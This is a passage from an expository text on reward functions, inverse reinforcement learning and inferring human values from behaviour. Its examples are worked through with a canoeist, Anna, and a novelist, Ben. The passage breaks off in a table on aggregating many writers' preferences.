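Anna dislikes being off course and paddling hard. Let her cost at each moment be *qx*² + *ru*², where *q* and *r* are positive weights, and her total cost be the sum of this over the whole trip. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the general solution, called the linear quadratic regulator, for a linear system with a quadratic cost. In Anna's case, the best controller is the feedback rule *u* = −*kx*, where *k* is called the gain. With a gain of 3, she paddles left at 6 metres per minute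 when she is 2 metres too far to the right.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually divide time into steps. Their standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a start state;
- transition probabilities *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*);
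- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action. The value of a policy is the expected total discounted reward from following it, *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …, and an optimal policy has the highest value. The reward function serves the same purpose as the cost in the canoe example, with the sign reversed.

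As an example, suppose Ben shows Anna a chapter of his novel every week, and is either confident or discouraged when he does so.

| Ben's state | Anna's action | Reward | Ben's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Praise | 1 | Confident |
| Confident | Criticise | 1.8 | Discouraged |
| Discouraged | Praise | 0 | Confident |
| Discouraged | Criticise | 0 | Discouraged |

If *γ* is 0.9 and Ben starts out confident, praising him every week is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Criticising him when he is confident and praising him when he is discouraged earns 1.8 every other week, which is worth 1.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5. So Anna should always praise. If *γ* is 0.5, the totals are 2 and 2.4, so she should alternate. The two strategies are worth the same when *γ* is 0.8. Two people with the same reward function can therefore behave differently, and a description of what they care about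 has to include how much they care about later weeks.

### Tasks that no reward captures

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If it is true, a reward function can represent any value system that consists of goals.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a version of this claim. They separated the task a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it to a learning agent. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that no Markov reward function can convey certain tasks in certain environments.

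Their main counterexample needs only two states and two actions. Suppose Ben asks Anna about his plot one week and his style the next, and keeps alternating whatever she answers. She thinks she should be frank about exactly one of them, because two frank answers would crush him and none would be dishonest. Let *F*₁ and *P*₁ be the total discounted rewards for always being frank about the plot and always praising it, and let *F*₂ and *P*₂ be the same for the style. The policies then have these values:

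| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frank about the plot, praise the style | Yes | *F*₁ + *P*₂ |
| Praise the plot, frank about the style | Yes | *P*₁ + *F*₂ |
| Frank about both | No | *F*₁ + *F*₂ |
| Praise both | No | *P*₁ + *P*₂ |

Whatever rewards we choose, the two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues mention "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another task of this sort.

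An even simpler counterexample involves a state that never occurs. Suppose Anna wants to be a person who would refuse a bribe, but nobody will ever offer her one. Her policy could include taking bribes, and she would still collect the same rewards.

Abel and colleagues found more counterexamples with an algorithm that either finds a reward function for a task or establishes that none exists. They ran it on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, reward could not express some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their goals at random, so these shares are little help in estimating how often reward would fail to express a real value. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) later describes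 the theorem as covering every finite environment, but the original theorem establishes only that some environments have tasks that reward cannot express.

One remedy is to give the model a memory. If the state includes what Anna said last week, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite produces the behaviour she wants. Another is to use several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward functions together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. For Anna, one reward could count frank answers and another praise, and a policy would be acceptable if both totals were above zero.

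### The axioms behind reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. The analysis starts with preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good as the other's.

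If these preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. We could then define the reward for an event as the change in utility that it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before the event, so it need not be Markov. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal *γ*-indifference. Write *t*·*A* for history *A* with the event *t* placed in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

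*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = *γ*(*t*)[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

where *γ*(*t*) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same event before two histories can shrink the difference between them, but it cannot enlarge or reverse it. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward function *r* and a discount *γ* for which *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*h*) for every history *h*. The reward function is unique up to a positive scale factor.

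Anna's rule about being frank exactly once breaks the fifth axiom because what she said earlier reverses her preference. If she was frank about the plot, she would rather praise the style, and if she praised the plot, she would rather be frank about the style. Debts, promises and apologies follow the same pattern. For example, whether she prefers to give Ben €50 may depend on whether he lent her €50 last week. The usual repair is to record the debt in the state, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) similarly adds a running total to the state. As Abel and Ho explain, this allows goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. However, the modeller must know which parts of the past matter to the person, and that is already a substantial claim about her values.

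The bribe example satisfies the axioms but conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that two policies are equally good if they produce identical histories. Someone who judges character by what a person would do under temptation has reason to reject that assumption.

The older axioms also make assumptions about goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must deny that goals can be incomparable or incommensurable, which rules out cases like Anna's, who is torn between staying in her country and emigrating. Researchers also disagree about what the axioms should apply to. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment, so an agent can value randomness in its own choices.

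### Several objectives, caution and possibility

The axioms are hard to apply to a particular goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives more usable results for three classes of goals. In the paper, a reward function must rank all policies correctly, because learning systems rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, and so the order of the imperfect ones matters. The question would be trivial if only the best policy mattered, since a reward of 1 for every action that a policy prescribes, and 0 for any other, makes that policy optimal.

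Skalse and Abate first consider goals with several objectives. Suppose Anna receives one reward for honesty and another for kindness. They prove that a single reward function can reproduce her way of combining the two only if that way is equivalent to a weighted sum. Outside trivial cases, a single reward function therefore cannot represent giving honesty strict priority, maximising whichever total is lower, or maximising kindness subject to a minimum of honesty. If Anna wants to raise the lower total, what she should do today depends on how honest and how kind she has been so far, but a Markov reward does not depend on that history.

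Bowling and colleagues show how goals with a minimum or a limit violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company requires its expected accident rate to stay below a limit. A slow route meets the limit and a fast route slightly exceeds it, so the company prefers the slow one. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives at all, the expected accident rate halves, both routes meet the limit, and the company prefers the fast one. Mixing the same third prospect, staying in the garage, into both options has reversed the company's preference, which the axiom rules out.

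Strict priorities violate continuity instead, as Anna's refusal to sell Ben's manuscript at any price did. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs any gain. They prove that representing such preferences requires a reward with two components, where the ordinary component counts only between options with the same risk of disaster. In their illustration, a planner gives up a high reward to take a safer path, but chooses the higher reward when both paths are equally dangerous. Optimal policies in these models keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward. But as in other lexicographic orderings, a tiny difference in the first priority, here the risk of disaster, overrides any difference in ordinary reward.

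A single reward function also has trouble representing caution. Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, while another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so a reward maximiser takes it. Economists model caution with a utility function that flattens out as the total reward rises. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward function can reproduce this flattening in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only in zero point and unit, so switching from one to the other cannot flatten the total. There are exceptions in particular environments, such as one in which every path ends at a different final state, but the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to use them.

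Skalse and Abate call their last class of goals modal, because these goals concern what could happen as well as what does. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. A designer with a complete map can express this goal by penalising every state from which there is no way back, but no single reward function expresses it in all environments. Freedom looks like a modal value, since Ben's freedom to ignore Anna's advice may matter to both of them even if he always follows it. A reward for what he does would not capture this.

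Reinforcement learning can still pursue some goals in all three classes, using special algorithms that researchers have built for them. The theorems also concern only exact expression, and Skalse and Abate leave open how much we would lose by approximating such a goal with an ordinary reward function. If the loss is small, a single reward may still be a good engineering tool for someone whose values it doesn't fully describe.

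### From the controller back to the cost

An observer can see a person's conduct but not her cost function, so he usually has to infer her values from what she does. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, investigated how to recover a criterion from an optimal policy. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, fully analyzed this inverse problem for linear systems with a single control variable, a fixed linear controller and a quadratic cost.

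We can solve the problem for Anna's canoe in a few lines. If she follows the rule *u* = −*kx*, her position changes at the rate (1 − *k*)*x*, so the canoe returns to the middle only if *k* is above 1. Starting from a distance *x*₀, her total cost is

*x*₀²(*q* + *rk*²) / 2(*k* − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the condition for the cheapest gain:

*q*/*r* = *k*² − 2*k*

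An observer who sees Anna use a gain of 3 can conclude that *q*/*r* = 9 − 6 = 3, which means she gives three times as much weight to being one metre off course as to paddling at one metre per minute. The observer cannot tell how much she cares about either in absolute terms, because weights of 3 and 1 produce the same behaviour as weights of 300 and 100. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) makes the same point for systems with many variables.

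The ratio is useful because it applies to other rivers. For a current of strength *a*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*, the condition becomes *q*/*r* = *k*² − 2*ak*. If the current is twice as strong, a ratio of 3 implies a gain of about 4.6. A machine that copied Anna's old gain of 3 would return to the middle more slowly than she would like, and in a current three times as strong it would not return at all.

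### Purposeful but not optimal

Suppose instead that Anna's gain is 1.5. The canoe still returns to the middle, and anyone watching would be sure that she is trying to keep it there. But the condition gives *q*/*r* = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, and a negative ratio would mean that she likes being off course or likes effort for its own sake. Even if she didn't mind distance and only wanted to get back eventually with the least effort, her best gain would be 2. Gains between 1 and 2 therefore keep the canoe in the river but are not optimal for any ordinary cost on distance and effort.

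We can still find a cost that fits if we allow other forms. The cost (*u* + 1.5*x*)² is zero when Anna follows her rule and positive otherwise. But this cost only restates the rule as a desire to follow it. In a current twice as strong, someone with this cost would keep the same gain and let the canoe drift into the bank.

More plausibly, Anna has misjudged the river. If she believes the current is half as strong as it is, so that *a* = 0.5, a gain of 1.5 is optimal for *q*/*r* = 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75. She might also be tired, or she might be correcting her position as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature, without weighing costs.

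An observer can have good evidence that someone is pursuing a goal without having evidence that she is optimising anything. If he assumes she is optimising, he may find no sensible cost function, or attribute a strange one to her. Bowling and colleagues similarly reply to the objection that people are irrational by arguing that a person's goals can satisfy the axioms even if her pursuit of them doesn't. This defends the reward hypothesis, but it means an observer needs a choice model, an assumption about how her values, beliefs and errors produce her behaviour.

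### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem for Markov decision processes, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. The intended uses were teaching machines skills by example and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

Their central result describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let **R** be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let **P** be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and **P**ₐ the matrix if the agent takes action *a* in every state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so **V** = **R** + *γ***PV**, and therefore **V** = (**I** − *γ***P**)⁻¹**R**, where **I** is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal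 if no other action leads to a better next state on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this step from the Bellman equation, the rule that links the value of a state to the values of its successors. Combining the two gives

(**P** − **P**ₐ)(**I** − *γ***P**)⁻¹**R** ≥ 0 for every action *a*

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies this condition, because if nothing matters to Anna, anything she does is optimal. The same is true if every state has a reward of 7. Ng and Russell therefore add a rule that favours rewards under which the observed policy is better than its alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the zero reward whenever a more informative one is available. But Ng and Russell chose this rule themselves, and Anna's behaviour provides no evidence that her actual reward makes her policy better by a wide margin.

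### Shaping

Zero rewards are easy to recognise, but other solutions look like real values. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 how to generate them with a method called potential-based shaping. Give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The added terms cancel over a whole trajectory, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). The first step adds *γ*Φ(*s*₁), the second subtracts it, and so on. Every policy's value from a given start state therefore changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

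For Ben's weekly chapters, let *γ* be 0.9, and let the discouraged state have a potential of 2 and the confident state a potential of 0.

| Ben's state | Anna's action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Praise | 1 | 1 |
| Confident | Criticise | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Discouraged | Praise | 0 | −2 |
| Discouraged | Criticise | 0 | −0.2 |

In the shaped version, Anna seems to love discouraging Ben and hate cheering him up. But constant praise is the best policy in both versions, so an observer who watches her follow it can never tell which version is right.

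Whether this is a real ambiguity about her values depends on what we take a reward to be. Abel and Ho argue that reward numbers are like the syntax of a language, and that their meaning is the preferences between policies that they express. On this view the two columns have the same meaning, just as two different sentences can, and the 3.6 is not a sign of cruelty. But if a reward corresponds to something in Anna, such as how pleased she is at that moment, the columns describe two different people, and we can't tell from her behaviour which one she is.

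### What data can and cannot settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classified the ambiguity that remains for different kinds of data. No amount of data can distinguish two reward functions that would produce the same data. So for each kind of data, they looked for the changes to a reward function that would leave the data unchanged. Besides shaping, these include redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same.

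| Unlimited data on | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal in every state | Everything except which actions are best |
| How often someone takes each action, if costlier errors are rarer in a known way | Shaping and redistribution |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials for all start states, the overall scale, and rewards for unreachable events |
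| Comparisons of parts of trajectories, with errors of the same kind | Only the rewards for impossible events |

In the last row, Anna's errors add information, although errors usually make data less informative. If she chooses one chapter over another 51% of the time, the difference in how much she values them is probably small, while 99% suggests a large one. Comparisons without errors would show only the order. Learning the size of the difference requires knowing the exact formula for her errors and having enough comparisons to measure each frequency.

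The ambiguity is often harmless. If a system will work in the environment where the observer collected the data, and its designer only wants an optimal policy, any reward function that fits Anna's optimal behaviour is enough. Most of the other data that Skalse and colleagues studied is also sufficient. The main exception is comparisons without errors, because knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough when the results of actions are uncertain. Even in the same environment, the ambiguity poses some danger if the system fails to find an optimal policy, since reward functions with the same optimal policy may rank other policies differently.

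The ambiguity becomes much more serious in a new environment. Suppose Ben has finished his novel, and frank criticism gives him an even chance of rewriting it or giving up writing. Praise has a guaranteed value of 1. Anna is frank. This fits a reward function that gives 10 to a rewrite and −6 to giving up, but it also fits one with those numbers swapped, because criticism has an expected value of 2 under both. A system trained on Anna's behaviour then has to advise Carl, who has a 90% chance of rewriting after criticism. Criticism has an expected value of 8.4 under the first function, so the system is frank, but −4.4 under the second, so it praises him.

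Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. For each affected state-action pair, the learned reward can have any average value and still fit the original data. This holds only if the reward depends on the outcome of the action. If it depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, although many reward functions still fit optimal behaviour. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

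An observer can narrow the possibilities by watching the same person in several environments. If Anna is frank with Carl too, the observer can reject the reward function that favours giving up. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) proposes a way to choose which environments to watch, since demonstrations are hard to collect. The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks those that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The paper reports that this method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers.

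More environments help only if the observer is right about how Anna chooses. Suppose she values rewriting at 10 and giving up at −6, but wrongly thinks that Carl is fragile and has only a 30% chance of rewriting. She then expects criticism to be worth −1.2, so she praises him. An observer who assumes that she knows the true odds will reject the correct reward function and keep the one in which she wants her friends to give up writing.

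## Values as hidden causes of choices

An observer who expects people to make mistakes can treat their values as latent variables, which are quantities that nobody can measure directly but that affect something measurable, as an infection affects a patient's temperature. On this view, Anna's values are among the causes of her choices, along with her beliefs, moods and errors, so each choice is noisy evidence about her values. To use that evidence, the observer needs a choice model that gives the probability of each choice for any values she might have.

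### From utilities to probabilities

The most common choice model has two derivations. The psychologist Duncan Luce started from an assumption about probabilities. If Anna is three times as likely to choose praise as frankness when those are her only options, she remains three times as likely when there are others. Each option *A* then has a positive strength *v*(*A*), and she chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. Since strengths are positive, we can write *v*(*A*) as exp *u*(*A*) and call *u*(*A*) the utility of *A*. For two options this gives

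P(*A* over *B*) = exp *u*(*A*) / [exp *u*(*A*) + exp *u*(*B*)] = 1 / (1 + exp[*u*(*B*) − *u*(*A*)])

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952.

In random utility theory, the same formula comes from an assumption about errors. Each time Anna chooses, she feels a utility for each option that equals *u* plus a random error, and she takes the option that feels best. If the errors are independent and all have the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the same formula. Normally distributed errors lead to Thurstone's older model, which gives similar probabilities.

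The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the utilities. With a gap of 0, Anna is equally likely to choose either option. With a gap of 1, the odds are *e* to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so she chooses the option with the higher utility with a probability of about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The observer can also estimate the gap from Anna's choices. If she praises Ben 73 times out of 100, the observer can estimate that she values praise about 1 unit more than frankness.

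That unit comes from the noise in the choices. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically may produce the same frequencies as someone who cares a little and chooses carefully, so an observer who sees only these choices can't tell the two people apart.

Luce's assumption also fails when options resemble each other. Suppose Anna is equally likely to be frank or to praise, and then realises she could praise Ben by email as well as by phone. The formula now gives frankness a probability of one third, but the new option gives her little reason to be less frank. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, and statisticians have since built models in which similar options have correlated errors.

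### Noisy planning and Bayesian inference

Researchers apply the same idea to plans by replacing the utility of an option with the long-run value of an action. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses *a* with probability proportional to exp[*αQ*(*s*, *a*)]. If *α* is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as *α* grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

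In the example of Ben's weekly chapters, with a discount factor of 0.9, praising a confident Ben has a value of 10 and criticising him has a value of 9.9. If *α* is 1, Anna praises him only 52% of the time, because the two values are so close. When he is discouraged, the values are 9 and 8.1, and she praises him 71% of the time. If *α* is 10, she praises him 73% of the time when he is confident and more than 99.9% of the time when he is discouraged.

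The observer can now use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs about her reward function *R*:

P(*R* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *R*) × P(*R*)

Suppose he thinks it equally likely that Anna prefers frankness by 1 unit or praise by 1 unit. If she is frank three times in a row, the probability that she prefers frankness rises from 50% to 95%. If she then chooses praise, it falls to 88%. Her behaviour can now also count against a reward function that is zero everywhere. A Boltzmann-rational agent with no preferences would choose at random, so it would be frank three times in a row only 12.5% of the time, compared with 39% for someone who prefers frankness by 1 unit.

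### False beliefs and temptation

Boltzmann rationality treats every departure from the best action as random, but many human errors are systematic. Under this model, someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop would appear to value smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) therefore adds false beliefs and inconsistency over time to the choice model.

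Hyperbolic discounting can represent inconsistency. It divides the utility of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. Let *k* be 1, and suppose Anna is walking to a vegetarian café worth 12 to her. Two steps before the café, she will pass a donut shop worth 6. From four steps before the shop, the donut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the café is worth 12/7 = 1.7, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café is worth 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. Exponential discounting, the kind used in Markov decision processes, never produces such a reversal.

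Evans and colleagues distinguish two types of agent. A Naive agent doesn't foresee the reversal, while a Sophisticated agent does and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. Their algorithm uses observed behaviour to calculate the probability of each of many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, type, discount rate and noise level.

In one of their examples, an agent walks towards the café by the shortest route, then turns into a donut shop on the way, although another branch was closer to where it started. If it had wanted a donut all along and knew about both branches, it would have gone to the closer one. The algorithm infers that the agent is either very noisy or Naive. If it is Naive, it must value the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut when it passes the shop. In another example, the agent chooses the donut shop on two outings, and on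 a third it takes the long way round to the café. The algorithm still gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, whereas a model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that it prefers donuts.

To find out whether people reason like this, Evans and colleagues showed them the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations, knowing that the agent had accurate beliefs and had previously favoured the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm's three most probable explanations were the same as theirs. In the experiment with three outings, 54% of 50 people thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin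 of error was 7 points, so this isn't clear evidence of a majority. All three experiments compare the algorithm with human judges, who could share its mistakes. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

### Any behaviour fits any values

If the observer can add biases to the model, he needs a way to tell biases from values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish them.

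Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it represents all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. They assume that an observer knows the person's whole policy *π*, including what she would do in situations that never arise. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = *π*. They prove that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that makes the pair (*p*, *R*) compatible with *π*. The proof uses the planner that outputs *π* whatever the reward function is.

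Suppose Anna always praises Ben's work. At least three different pairs fit her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | Positive for making Ben happy |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | Negative for making Ben happy |
| Indifferent: praises whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything |

The anti-rational pair predicts the same choices because its two reversals cancel out. Anna hates making Ben happy, but she always does the opposite of what would satisfy her values, so she makes him happy. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so for any pair of a planner and a reward function, there is another with the opposite values that produces the same choices.

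This ambiguity is more serious than the one for optimal agents. An observer can reduce that one by watching the agents in several environments, but the anti-rational Anna would act like the rational one in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine adopts, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Without further assumptions, that function might be the human one.

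### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The hope is that an anti-rational Anna is a needlessly complicated theory. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that she isn't:

1. Let the complexity of an object be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
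2. Any compatible pair yields the policy if we apply the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
3. A short program can also turn the policy into a compatible pair. One such pair is the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
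4. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
5. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes very little code. The pair that most people would consider reasonable is therefore about as simple as its double with the opposite values.
6. The reasonable pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains information that isn't in the policy, namely how far each action falls short of what the person wants.

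Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate that extra information with an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to include the size of the bias and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first five steps hold for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest program, but they would first need to know which pair is reasonable. The sixth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

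Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Counting a program's running time leaves the indifferent pair as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex rules out the three basic degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

### Assumptions that separate values from errors

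Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can know what others want. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A normative assumption specifies which parts of a person's conduct express her values and which are errors. They compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour alone to David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

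The most obvious one is that people are roughly rational. Requiring a planner that would do fairly well with any reward function excludes both the anti-rational planner and the indifferent one. But a rational planner could still have a reward of 1 for doing exactly what Anna does. We therefore also need to restrict what people can value, for example to outcomes such as Ben's happiness rather than the acts themselves.

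Armstrong has suggested another possibility, which is to count regret as evidence about a person's reward. If Anna praises Ben and later wishes she had been honest, the praise was probably a lapse. This matches how people judge themselves, but some people regret almost everything they do, and others regret sensible gambles that turned out badly.

The observer could also ask Anna what she values. The theorem still applies to her answer, because speaking is part of her policy, and an anti-rational Anna would claim the opposite of her real values. To believe her, the observer must assume that she knows her values and reports them honestly. That is usually a good assumption, but in experiments on choice blindness, people have explained why they preferred a photograph of a face that they had rejected.

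Neuroscience may provide evidence about values that is missing from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win. Suppose we can read the procedure in her head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from his confident manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose. Both procedures lead her to call. To interpret them, however, we have to know which internal quantity represents "my chance of winning", and brain cells aren't labelled with what they represent. We would also have to decide which brain processes count as values. Luke Muehlhauser, for example, has proposed counting only the system that plans ahead, and not habits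 or reflexes, which is another normative assumption.

Finally, the observer could learn about Anna's errors from tasks where he already knows her goal. If she is trying to win at chess, her bad moves are mistakes, and they may show how far ahead she plans. He could then correct for the same short-sightedness when interpreting her other choices. This works only if she plans the same way across tasks, and someone who looks five moves ahead at chess may not plan beyond the end of the month when spending money.

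### When the choice model is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies two main ways to make a choice model more accurate. Researchers can add known biases by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or learn the model from data.

A researcher who adds biases by hand may add the wrong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the last nights and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that models her as a hyperbolic discounter might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

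Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner. Their simulated agents moved around a grid containing good and bad locations, and sometimes slipped sideways. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some couldn't see far ahead. A neural network learned how an agent turned rewards into movements, and the researchers then used it in reverse to infer unknown rewards from movements. One version first trained the network on tasks with known rewards, while the other learned the planner and the rewards together, starting from the assumption that the agent was close to optimal.

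Learning the planner could produce better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost much more accuracy than learning the biases gained, so an exact but slightly wrong model of rationality did better. This result reflected the limits of 2019's networks as much as those of the idea, and Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve with better planners. Even then, it would need the normative assumptions that they built into it.

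Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small behavioural bias that the choice model omits can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. For example, under the Bradley–Terry formula, if Anna chooses *A* over *B* 999 times in 1,000, the utility gap is 6.9, and if she does so 99,999 times in 100,000, it is 11.5. A change of less than 0.001 in the probability therefore changes the inferred gap by 4.6.

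Hong and Bhatia put more weight on a positive result, that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the choice model, so better models of people are sure to help. They checked this in control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They derived the exact conditions under which behaviour can depart from the assumed model without pushing the error in the reward above a given limit, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. The papers are compatible, since both allow for large errors in the worst case. They differ over how reassuring the better cases are, which depends on whether real human biases satisfy Hong and Bhatia's assumptions.

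Irrational behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole with two different rewards beyond it. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't learn which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

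Most of these models assume that a person's biases stay the same, but people learn. A beginner in a canoe may hit the bank ten times without wanting to. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone improve. They model the learner in two ways: either her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or she gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. For each model, they prove either guarantees for certain methods of inferring her preferences or that no such guarantee is possible. Both models assume that she is getting better at achieving what she wants, rather than that she is already competent.

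### Many people, one utility function

The latent variable may also differ between people. Suppose a company trains a program to comment on manuscripts. It asks many writers to choose between comment *A*, which is brief and friendly, and comment *B*, which explains how to fix a serious fault.

| Group | Share of writers | Utility of *A* | Utility of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 60% | 1 | 0 |
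| Writers facing a deadline | 40% | 0 | 10 |

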